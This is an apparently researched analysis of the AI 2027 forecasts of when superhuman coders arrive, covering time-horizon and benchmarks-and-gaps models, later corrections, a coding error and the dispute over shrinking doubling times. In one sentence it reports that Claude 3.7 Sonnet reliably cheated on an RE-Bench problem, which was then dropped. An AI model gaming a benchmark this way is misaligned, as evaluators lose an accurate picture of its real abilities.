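Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's, yet their forecast dates are less than two months apart under superexponential growth and a year apart under exponential growth. The gaps are this small partly because Lifland assumes a larger research speedup. With that speedup applied to both required horizons, the gaps would be about four months under superexponential growth and 16 months under exponential growth.

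The starting doubling time matters at least as much as the growth shape. Raising it from 2.5 to 9 months, the ends of the 80% interval, moves Lifland's superexponential date from March 2026 to July 2028 and the exponential date from February 2027 to September 2031 or later. With exponential growth and METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the date would have been about April 2030. That is 19 months after September 2028, nearly the same as the difference between the two branches.

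### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

The benchmarks-and-gaps model breaks the path to SC into stages. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research-engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, dropping one because an AI could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated when an AI averaged 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score with eight hours per problem. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past high scores reached 1.5 during 2026, and the forecasters then adjusted that result using their judgement. Jurkovic's 80% interval for saturation ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

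An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still fall short of an SC in several ways, because the benchmark's problems are short, involve little existing code, and let the AI check its score at any time. For each shortfall, the forecasters described a harder milestone and estimated how many months it would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to reach it from the previous milestone. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed separate estimates. The table gives the median estimate for each gap in months.

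| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The growth shape directly affects only the first row, and its effect there is small. Lifland put the 80% horizon of an AI that saturates RE-Bench at about 2.7 hours and the horizon needed for the first milestone at about 90 hours, a gap of about five doublings. The central doubling time at that stage is three months, so the gap takes 15 months at a constant pace, or about 12 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The published medians are a little higher because they come from simulated draws.) The 10% rule saves about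 three months at the 2024 pace, compared with 38 months in Lifland's time-horizon-extension model.

That comparison slightly understates the role of faster growth. The forecasters had already lowered their estimate of the doubling time at saturation, partly because the trend might have sped up by then. titotal objected that this makes no sense for runs where growth is not superexponential. The AI Futures Project replied that it had tried to balance the growth shapes in a single estimate, and agreed that the implementation was not ideal.

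The time-horizon-extension model puts all the differences between METR's tasks and real work into one number, the required horizon. If doubling times shrink fast enough, raising that number from one month to ten years hardly delays the forecast arrival of superhuman coders. The benchmarks-and-gaps model adds time for each gap separately, including six months for learning to work without ready feedback, regardless of how the time horizon changes. Lifland preferred this model for that reason and gave it significantly more weight.

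The research speedup applies here too, and the same coding error affected it. Lifland and Jurkovic also expected growth in computing power to halve from 2029 because investment could not keep rising as fast. They assumed a similar slowdown in the contribution of human researchers if a superhuman coder had not arrived by about 2028. Simulation runs in which it does not arrive in the first few years therefore tend to take much longer, which pushes the late end of the forecast range further out.

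### The published forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts for SC as of April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets. The last row gives the forecasters' overall views, which account for factors left out of the models.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
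| Overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the time-horizon-extension model. This falls between the January 2027 and September 2028 dates of the two main branches, as expected from a mixture that weights them equally. The simulation gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland's median from the benchmarks-and-gaps model was December 2028.

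FutureSearch's median of 2032 is the latest from either model because its forecasters expected almost everything other than the time-horizon gap and RE-Bench saturation to take longer. The time-horizon trend does not explain the later date, since FutureSearch's estimate for that gap was the shortest of the three. Its interval for saturating RE-Bench was the same as Lifland's. Adding the medians in the gap table gives about 75 months for FutureSearch, 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic, though medians do not add exactly.

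The largest difference was over feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. FutureSearch thought much of the agents' success came from adjusting initial settings until the score improved. Real projects rarely offer such a score. FutureSearch also expected AIs to struggle with the shifting and unstated priorities of the many people involved in a company's work. Someone who shared these doubts could accept that doubling times would shrink rapidly and still expect SC in the 2030s.

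All three forecasters' overall views were later than the models' medians. Lifland's moved furthest, to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland attributes this to the chance that the model was flawed or missed important factors, and to other methods that mostly pointed to later dates. He did not calculate this adjustment, which was larger than the 20 months between the two growth branches. Corrections over the following months supported it by moving the model's dates later.

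### Why the scenario takes place in 2027

In *AI 2027*, the leading company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than any of the overall medians. The date did not come from the time-horizon trend. Work on the scenario began in early 2024, more than a year before METR published the trend. At that point Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had a median of 2027 for AGI. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train it for those.

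In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved the median to 2028, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. The scenario was nearly finished, and shifting its events by a year would have taken a lot of work, so the team kept the original date, which was still close to the year the team thought most likely. The team wrote in the scenario's first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that the scenario depicts "something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat later.

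The mix of growth shapes helps explain why the mode came before the median. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total time has an upper limit, however long the required horizon. At Lifland's median values, even an unlimited required horizon would put SC in May 2027, only about five months later than a ten-year horizon does. Lifland's uncertainty about the required horizon, which ranges from a month to 1,200 years, therefore adds little spread to the late side of the superexponential runs. These runs cluster in the first few years and produce an early peak, while the exponential and subexponential runs stretch over decades. But superexponential runs make up only 45% of Lifland's total, so the median comes after some of the slower runs have also reached SC.

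The forecast from Lifland's time-horizon-extension model peaked in 2026, and the one from the benchmarks-and-gaps model peaked in 2027, so March 2027 is a plausible date under both. It is close to the time-horizon-extension model's date with superexponential growth and 18 months earlier than that model's date with exponential growth.

The time-horizon chart on the scenario's website reflected the same choice, although its curve was not a run of either model. The team meant to draw a line on which each doubling took 15% less calendar time than the last, ending with SC in March 2027, but an error in the plotting code distorted the published version. According to the AI Futures Project, the 15% can be read as a rough allowance for the research speedup on top of the usual shrinkage in doubling time. That reading is consistent with the 17% average in the superexponential branch. The chart therefore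 showed only the superexponential half of the mixture and left out the exponential runs, to which Lifland had given equal weight.

Press coverage later confused the mode with the median. When the team published a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared its output at median parameters with the scenario's date of 2027, as the AI Futures Project complained in January 2026. The comparable figures from April 2025 were the median forecasts for AGI, which were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Measuring from 2027 instead makes the delay look one year longer for Kokotajlo and four years longer for Lifland.

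## Corrections to the AI 2027 model and tests without shrinking doublings

In April 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon-extension model was August 2027. It moved to February 2029 when Lifland updated the model in May, and to November 2029 once the team had also fixed a coding error. Most of this 27-month delay came from changes to how much AI speeds up research, and a smaller part from changes to when doublings begin to shrink. The starting horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder needs and the initial doubling time stayed the same.

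The AI Futures Project reported in its December reply to titotal that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The early part of the forecast moved less than the median did. In the May version, the most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027. The early end of the 80% interval moved from October 2025 to April 2026, and the late end from 2039 to 2052. In many runs, doublings still got shorter from the start, and those runs still finished early.

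### The May 2025 update

Lifland described the update in an appendix to his and Jurkovic's forecast, though the co-authors did not necessarily agree with what he wrote. Peter Johnson, an outside critic of the model, had suggested or inspired all the changes. The AI Futures Project later paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for their criticism.

The table gives each change's effect on Lifland's median, in months. A plus sign means a later date.

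| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Schedule for when doublings start to shrink | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | +1 | +1 |
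| Actual change in the median | +18 | +15 |

Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each figure, so a difference of a month or two could be noise. The separate effects add up to 21 months for the first model and 13 for the second, which are close to the actual changes.

Adding diminishing returns had the largest effect. In the April version, a research multiplier of five made algorithms improve five times as fast for as long as the multiplier stayed at five. The May version uses the multiplier to increase research effort, and assumes that each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress.

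An invented example shows why this slows progress. Suppose that without AI, a company's total research effort doubles every year, from 100 units to 200 to 400, which gives steady progress of one doubling a year. Then suppose AI makes the effort added each year five times as large. The total goes from 100 to 600 in the first year, which is 2.6 doublings. It reaches 1,600 in the second year, another 1.4 doublings, and 3,600 in the third, another 1.2. The multiplier is still five, but progress is nearly back to its old pace because each new doubling starts from a much larger total. Progress stays fast only if AI keeps getting better at research.

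Lifland made the second change in May. Until then, each run had a 45% chance of shrinking doubling times, drawn once at the start. After the change, doubling times shrink from the start in only 25% of runs, but the chance that they have begun to shrink rises as the horizon gets longer and eventually passes 45%.

Lifland's reason was that the case for shrinking doublings is stronger at long horizons than at short ones. In the April version, someone who entered a much shorter starting horizon would still get a 45% chance that doublings would start shrinking immediately, although the argument for this would be much weaker. A schedule can tie the chance to the horizon, but anyone who lowers the starting horizon still has to extend the schedule to shorter horizons by hand.

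The schedule makes shrinking doublings more likely overall at long horizons, but it moved the time-horizon-extension date five months later because shrinking saves the most time when it starts early. At Lifland's medians and the 2024 pace of progress, shrinking from the first doubling cuts the time to reach a ten-year horizon from 77 months to 39. If shrinking starts only when the horizon reaches a 40-hour work week, after more than seven full-length doublings, the time is 64 months, and only about a third of the saving remains.

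The same change brought the date forward by only a month in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which depends very little on the time horizon. That model starts extending the horizon only after an AI has saturated RE-Bench, at a median of about 2.7 hours, while the other model starts at 15 minutes. In April both models used a 45% chance of shrinking doublings, but the schedule gives the benchmarks-and-gaps model a higher chance than the other because its starting horizon is longer.

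Lifland also let the shrinkage vary between runs instead of fixing it at 10%. At the 2024 pace, reaching the same ten-year horizon takes 54 months with 5% shrinkage and 29 months with 15%. But the change moved the median by only one month, presumably because the faster and slower draws largely offset each other.

The new forecasts of research staff and computing power did not change the time-horizon-extension median, but together they made the benchmarks-and-gaps median six months later. This is probably because benchmarks-and-gaps runs tend to last longer, so more of them reach the years when Lifland expected growth in staff and computing power to slow.

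### The interpolation error

The May version still contained a coding error in the research speedup. The code had to fill in the speedup multiplier's values between Lifland's two estimates, 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives.

Lifland meant to do this with the part of the multiplier above 1, because going from a 10% speedup to a 20% speedup seemed about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The starting speedup is then 0.1 and the final one 7.5. Halfway along, the speedup is their geometric mean:

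1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Both curves start and end at the same values, but the incorrect one rises much sooner. At its halfway point, overall progress is about twice the 2024 pace, when it should be about 1.4 times.

According to the AI Futures Project, fixing this error alone would have moved the original model's median about nine months later. The corrected median of November 2029 is also nine months later than the May median of February 2029.

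A calculation at Lifland's April medians gives a similar answer. The research speedup cuts the time needed to 52% of what it would be at the 2024 pace with the error, and to 65% with the correct formula. Correcting the formula therefore delays the superexponential branch by about five months and the exponential branch by about ten, a range that includes nine months.

titotal found the error by running the model backwards. Extended into the past, the faulty formula gives multipliers below 1, which would mean that early AI systems made research slower than having no AI at all. At Lifland's medians with constant doubling times, this happens less than four months before the simulation starts. The correct formula can never go below 1.

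To see whether the intended version did better, the AI Futures Project asked six people, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, to guess how much earlier AI models had sped up research. The six put the multiplier at 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, relative to a baseline of 1 for GPT-2, and the corrected curve roughly matched their guesses for earlier models. The comparison shows that the formula agrees with the team's beliefs about past speedups, but it doesn't measure the speedups themselves.

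The correction also changed which growth shape fits METR's past measurements better. The error had understated the speed of research in earlier years, which lengthened the earlier doublings. Constant doublings therefore happened to fit the slower progress before 2024 fairly well, while shrinking doublings fit it poorly. After the fix, shrinking doublings fit much better, while constant ones missed the three earliest models by more. The AI Futures Project attributed the good fit largely to luck, since it had not run this check before publishing. The constant version was also bound to miss the early models, because its doubling time of about 4.7 months is shorter than METR's long-run figure of seven months. The improved fit is therefore weak evidence that doublings shrink.

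Lifland found another mistake in the estimate of how long it would take to make a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough. Lifland had based the estimate on speed and cost, but speed and the number of copies would have been a better basis. Redoing it that way gives about nine months using the trend on RE-Bench and about 22 months using data on the price of running AI models. Both figures are above the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median of 6.9 months but within its range of one to 48 months. This mistake is also unrelated to growth shape, and correcting it would also make the forecast later.

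### Switching off the causes of faster growth

Growth in the model can speed up through shrinking doublings, which Lifland calls inherent superexponential growth, and through the research speedup. In the May appendix to his forecast with Jurkovic, Lifland plotted the results with each of these removed separately and with both removed.

In June 2025 Lifland roughly estimated how ruling out inherent superexponential growth, while accepting the rest of the May model, would change the forecast. A superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but would still have more than a 10% chance.

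Removing the research speedup on the way to a superhuman coder moves the median in the April version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model from December 2028 to March 2031. This 27-month shift is as large as that from all of the 2025 corrections to the other model combined.

The table shows the remaining combinations for the time-horizon-extension model, calculated by hand from the published April medians with the same steps used for the two branches. According to the AI Futures Project, running the model at median values gives nearly the same date as the median of the full simulation, so a single run per cell is a reasonable guide.

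| Research speedup | Doublings 10% shorter each time | Constant doublings |
|---|---|---|
| As in the April code | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| With the error fixed | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| None | autumn 2028 | late 2031 |

In the April code, removing either the shrinking doublings or the speedup from AI delays the January 2027 forecast by about 20 months. Removing both delays it by almost five years, considerably more than the two separate delays combined, because shrinking doublings leave fewer months of work for AI to speed up.

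Fixing the error made the assumed shape of growth more important. In the corrected row, switching from shrinking to constant doublings delays the forecast by about 25 months. Removing the research speedup from the mid-2027 forecast delays it by only about 15 months. Diminishing returns, which the table leaves out, would weaken the speedup further and widen this difference.

The late-2031 date is probably too early for someone who expects neither effect, because it assumes that computing power and research staff keep growing as they did in 2024. If progress from people halved in 2028 and progress from computing power halved in 2029, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed elsewhere, the date would be about 2035.

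At least one outside user reran the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve seemed suspicious. In the April time-horizon-extension model, this leaves mostly constant doubling times, with a 10% chance of lengthening ones. The median should therefore fall somewhat after September 2028, the exponential branch's median, and more than a year after the published August 2027. Someone who rejected shrinking doublings entirely would have had good reason to move the April forecast later by a year or more, even without finding an error in the code.

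### How much of the delay came from growth shape

The revisions to the model kept the assumption of shrinking doublings and changed only when the shrinking begins and how much it varies. In the time-horizon-extension model, the new schedule accounts for five months of the shift in the forecast, and the uncertainty about the shrinkage accounts for one. Diminishing returns account for 13 months and correcting the interpolation error for nine. The two remaining changes, both to software's share of progress, add a net two months.

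These effects overlap, so they add up to 30 months, slightly more than the actual delay of 27. Growth shape explains about a fifth of the delay, or five to six months. Nearly three-quarters, or about 20 months, came from correcting an overestimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace human coders. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the two changes to growth shape cancel out, so the 15-month delay in May came entirely from other causes.

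The corrected time-horizon-extension median of November 2029 was close to Lifland's overall April forecast of 2030, which allowed for the chance that the model was flawed. In July 2025 he still moved his overall median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 because of the corrections, rather than treating them as something he had already allowed for.

In its next model, released in December 2025, the AI Futures Project put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier models had, in significant part because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. But the team now thought that its original 45% confidence in shrinking doublings had been too low.

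## The dispute over shrinking doubling times

titotal found the coding error while making a broader case against shrinking doublings. In the April model, Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, titotal saw no justification for even 40%. Six months later, the AI Futures Project replied that 45% had been too low. With the coding error fixed, the choice between this curve and constant doublings was worth about 25 months in Lifland's forecast.

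### A fixed date for infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described their rule in a sentence, and titotal turned it into an equation. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon at time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt / T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

When α is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket shrinks to zero at t = T₀ / α, which is December 2028 with the April inputs. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite then. For later dates the formula gives complex numbers, as titotal found when looking up the horizon for 2030.

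The starting horizon only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect the date when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tested the full simulation by lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Yet the change adds 36 doublings, which would take 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. titotal accepted that such a curve might still be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for choosing it.

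The AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It argued that the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a curve that starts lower should still have the original doubling time when it reaches 15 minutes. The Project's example starts at one millisecond and has a doubling time of five months at 15 minutes. Under the 10% rule, the first doubling would take about 40 months, and the horizon would need 29 years to grow to 15 minutes.

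That deals with the nanosecond case, but it helps less with an ordinary measurement error. If real work is so much harder than METR's tasks that the true horizon in March 2025 was 90 seconds, the doubling time METR observed would still be the doubling time at that horizon. A forecaster could not lengthen it to fit the curve, so the date when the horizon becomes infinite would not change. Lifland's May change, which made the chance of shrinking doubling times depend on the horizon, is a better fix.

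### The original arguments

In April, Lifland and Jurkovic noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training: a rumoured seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4, but only one for xAI's Grok 3. They thought that allowing for this would strengthen the case for shrinking doubling times. titotal pointed out that allowing for it would weaken the case, because shortening delays make the trend in releases too steep. If a company finishes two models 12 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only six months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in their first reply, in the comments under titotal's post.

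The speedup in METR's trend since 2024 was weak evidence too. titotal thought it could just as well be a one-time shift to a new constant pace, or a temporary burst from training AIs on long sequences of actions. By December the AI Futures Project agreed that the speedup was not strong evidence and said the project relied more on conceptual arguments. It had also raised its median estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, which makes the forecast date later whatever shape the growth takes.

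The remaining support for the 10% rule was a guess elsewhere in *AI 2027* that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. The guess fits the rule, under which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because each range contains about six doublings and 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. titotal was sceptical that the guess holds for people and extremely sceptical that it holds for language models. An amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. An AI also has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

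As an extreme case, titotal noted in the comments that the forecasters' median values have the horizon growing from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and algorithmic breakthroughs do not come at predictable times. AI's help with research cannot explain the growth either, because the forecasters modeled it separately. titotal suspected that they were counting the same acceleration twice.

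The table also applies the 10% rule to shorter horizons, starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the doubling time stayed constant, the growth in each row would take 15 months.

| Tenfold increase in horizon | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 hours | 11 months |
| 10 to 100 hours | 8 months |
| 1 to 10 work-years | 3.4 months |
| 1,000 to 10,000 work-years | 5 weeks |

Lifland's target for a superhuman coder was a time horizon of ten years, so the forecast never uses the last row. The objection is weaker at 3.4 months, which is longer than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But there still needs to be a reason why, without extra help from AI, a tenfold increase would take less than a third as long as it did a few years earlier.

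The AI Futures Project expects doubling times to shrink because long tasks use the same few skills repeatedly. People break a long task into parts, try one, and then move on, try again or change the plan. At every level of the work, they need to plan, choose promising directions and notice mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge of many unrelated subjects, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends more on these general skills. Lifland expects progress on the longer tasks to come more suddenly because improving a general skill helps everywhere.

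This argument gives a reason for doubling times to shrink but no estimate of how quickly they would. If every hour of work carried the same small risk of a fatal mistake, doubling the horizon would always require halving that risk, and later doublings would not necessarily be easier than earlier ones. They get easier if AIs' ability to recover from mistakes improves fast enough to outweigh the extra chances to make them. Lifland counts error correction among the general skills but offers no measurement of how fast it improves. He told AXRP that he had struggled to write out the argument in a formally sound way.

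### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it gave roughly the right past. With Jurkovic's medians, the curve with shrinking doublings missed METR's measurements badly. The constant one came closer without fitting well. The research speedup looked wrong too. AI progress in 2025 came out 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

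The AI Futures Project got nearly the same result with Lifland's medians and traced it to the coding error. A rough calculation, which the Project did not publish, uses Lifland's April medians to show the effect on one data point. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds. The table shows when each curve, extended back in time, reaches two seconds.

| Growth shape | With the error | With the error fixed |
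|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | late 2015 | spring 2019 |
| Constant doublings | early 2021 | late 2021 |

Fixing the error moves the curve with shrinking doubling times from almost five years too early to about one year too early. The curve with a constant doubling time becomes less accurate, going from about eight months too late to almost a year and a half too late.

The backward runs therefore no longer count against shrinking doubling times, which removes one of titotal's better objections, but they add little support either. The Project gives less weight to models before GPT-3.5 because METR measured them on a separate set of very short tasks, and it doubts that GPT-3 had a meaningful 80% horizon. It also said that the slight upward bend in the past data was little evidence for shrinking doubling times compared with the conceptual arguments.

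### Six curves through the same points

titotal tested the published curves and also fitted new ones to METR's data. Fitting the *AI 2027* formula without the research speedup gave a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The 8.4% is close to the 10% the forecasters had picked without much thought. The fitted curve becomes infinite by 2030.

titotal then tried a curve called "quadexp", on which the number of doublings per year starts at about 2.2 and rises by 0.2 every year. It has the same number of parameters and fits about equally well, but its horizon in 2030 is only a few months. Doubling times shrink on both curves, and METR's 11 data points were too few to show how fast. In the first reply, Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though quadexp felt less plausible to him.

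To show how much the choice matters, titotal drew six curves, each with a story about why some data points deserve more weight than others. The dates show when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland thought a superhuman coder needs.

| Curve | Story | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling is 20% shorter, and the early models don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
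| *AI 2027* | Each doubling is 10% shorter, and AI speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Progress speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR | The long-run pace continues unchanged | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at about ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six, did not think them equally likely, and called the ten-hour ceiling arbitrary. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog.

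Measurements since then have ruled out the two fastest curves. Both put the 80% horizon above 1.5 months by mid-2026, but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, probably at the easier 50% level. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, it was near seven hours. That is well above METR's long-run curve and between the new normal and quadexp curves. Horizons could still level off at some higher value. Of the new normal and quadexp, the curve with a constant doubling time gives dates two years earlier for each target because it starts from a faster pace.

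### Human time and intrinsic difficulty

Kwa and colleagues argued that an AI able to do everything human experts do would have an infinite time horizon, and that a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The AI Futures Project now considers this argument central, though Lifland and Jurkovic did not fully endorse it in April because METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not whether they outperform people. METR's human testers also failed more often on longer tasks. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, and the AI's horizon will be finite even if it beats every human.

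titotal rejected the idea of infinity more firmly. A thousand-year task is one that would take an immortal computer science graduate with internet access a thousand years, and titotal first wrote that an AI able to do such tasks reliably would be a superintelligence. After readers pointed out that some existing software has taken a thousand person-years to build, titotal changed this to "extremely powerful". Another commenter replied that the AI would get proportionally more time for the longer task, just as the graduate does. It would need to match the graduate, which is less than doing anything imaginable.

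Much of this disagreement comes from two definitions of a task's length. The AI Futures Project uses a human-relative definition, in which length is the time people take to do the task. Others treat length as a stand-in for intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps. An infinite horizon sounds absurd under the intrinsic definition, because some tasks will have too many steps for any AI, however capable. Under the human-relative definition, an infinite horizon only requires an AI to do whatever people can do, at the required success rate. The Project said it had not seen a precise version of the intrinsic definition that anyone could extrapolate to a high level of ability.

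Shrinking doubling times may therefore reflect the unit of measurement more than the pace of AI progress. The Project does not expect every measure of AI ability to speed up this way. Its best guess is that the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index will rise linearly as effective compute grows exponentially. The equivalent for time horizons would be a constant doubling time. An AI could improve steadily on that index while its horizon in human time shot up to infinity.

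In its reply, the Project also addressed the doubt about absolute success rates. It requires the AI to work as fast as a typical company programmer and to use no more than a proportional share of computing power, so the AI gets more time and computing power for longer tasks. The Project then considered how the success rate of an AI with better long-task skills than people might change as tasks get longer. The rate might rise, or fall but level off above 80%, and in both cases the 80% horizon is infinite. It might also drop below 80% at some enormous length, which the Project thought much less likely but did not dismiss.

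Lifland supported this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times faster than normal, and so have time for 100 attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 87% of the time. The argument holds only if the attempts are independent and the coders can tell when they have succeeded. A team that misunderstands what the customer wants will misunderstand it on all 100 attempts, and FutureSearch expected AI to struggle most on long projects with vague goals.

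The Project also argued that even if a superintelligence had a finite horizon, say a million years, constant doublings close to the past trend might be too slow to reach it by the time other methods predict superintelligence. This depends on how early those methods predict it. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, constant doublings of 4.5 months reach a million work-years in mid-2037 and a billion in 2041, so someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s doesn't need to assume that doubling times shrink.

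Under some definitions, an AI's time horizon can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how steeply success falls with task length for AIs and for METR's human testers. On that measure, the horizon becomes infinite once the AI's slope matches the human one, as Claude Opus 4.5's more or less did. The title's figure equals about 3.7 million work-years. A commenter doubted both the trend and the model's measured horizon, and better-paid human testers might well have set a tougher standard. Still, no company could replace its programmers with Opus 4.5, so an infinite horizon relative to humans does not guarantee a superhuman coder.

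### From eventual infinity to a 10% rule

Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, doubling times need not shrink while it grows from 15 minutes to ten years, the range Lifland's forecast depends on. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, but its best guess is that doubling times would start shrinking earlier and do so gradually. Lifland told AXRP that, in that case, success rates should fall less steeply with task length as AIs get better at long tasks. He thought this was perhaps not happening yet.

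For the December reply, Lifland also tried to estimate the rate of shrinking directly. He judged how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without knowing what his answers implied for the formula. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a per-doubling factor of 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave 0.7. In working time, these factors mean that the jump in weeks takes about two-thirds as much progress as the jump in hours, and the jump in years takes about an eighth as much as the jump in weeks. From his own coding experience, Lifland expected substantial shrinking to begin at horizons between weeks and months.

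The table compares four curves that all become infinite. Each starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and none includes the research speedup.

| How doublings shrink | One month | Ten years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each from the start | July 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 7% each up to one week, then 30% (Lifland's estimates) | October 2027 | February 2028 | February 2028 |
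| Not at all up to one week, then 10% each | August 2028 | March 2030 | September 2031 |
| Not at all up to ten years, then 10% each | September 2028 | April 2031 | January 2035 |

The infinity argument fits every row equally well, yet the rows' dates for a ten-year horizon differ by more than three years. In the last row, the horizon becomes infinite, but the forecast date is the same as with constant doublings. The argument alone therefore does not support a 10% reduction in doubling time over the range that matters.

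Lifland's estimates support something like it, since the first two rows differ by no more than three months for the one-month and ten-year horizons. But they are one person's intuitions, and taken literally they imply that the horizon goes from ten years to infinity in under two weeks. Lifland called them weak evidence, though substantial given how little else was available. He considered 0.7 too aggressive and a poor fit to the past. He tried other formulas, found no better one that was similarly simple, and settled on a median of 0.92. This is almost exactly the value titotal got by fitting the same formula to METR's data.

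By the August 2026 interview, Lifland gave about 90% to shrinking doubling times and 10% to constant or lengthening ones. The change from 45% is smaller than it seems, because shrinking in April 2025 always meant that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, while the 90% covers a wide range of reductions, some as small as 1%. With a 1% reduction, the horizon reaches ten years only five months earlier than with constant doubling times.

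Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on, and he called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. He gave METR's past data some weight in setting how fast doubling times shrink, but he was unsure how much they should count. Using them felt a bit like cheating to him because his belief that doubling times will eventually shrink does not depend on them.

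Filan's example matters less for the coding milestone, because an error in the rate at which doubling times shrink affects the date of an infinite horizon much more than the date when the horizon reaches a useful length. If each doubling took 1.9% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in January 2045, 16 years later than under the 10% rule. It would reach ten years in mid-2030, only a little over two years later.

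In January 2026, METR called the case for time horizons eventually becoming infinite a good argument, but warned that the AI Futures Project's newer model was highly sensitive to the exact shape of the time-horizon curve, on which there was little data. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives an example in which, with parameters handcrafted for 2027, changing the per-doubling factor from 0.85 to 1 moves the forecast date for superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034.

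## The AI Futures Model of December 2025

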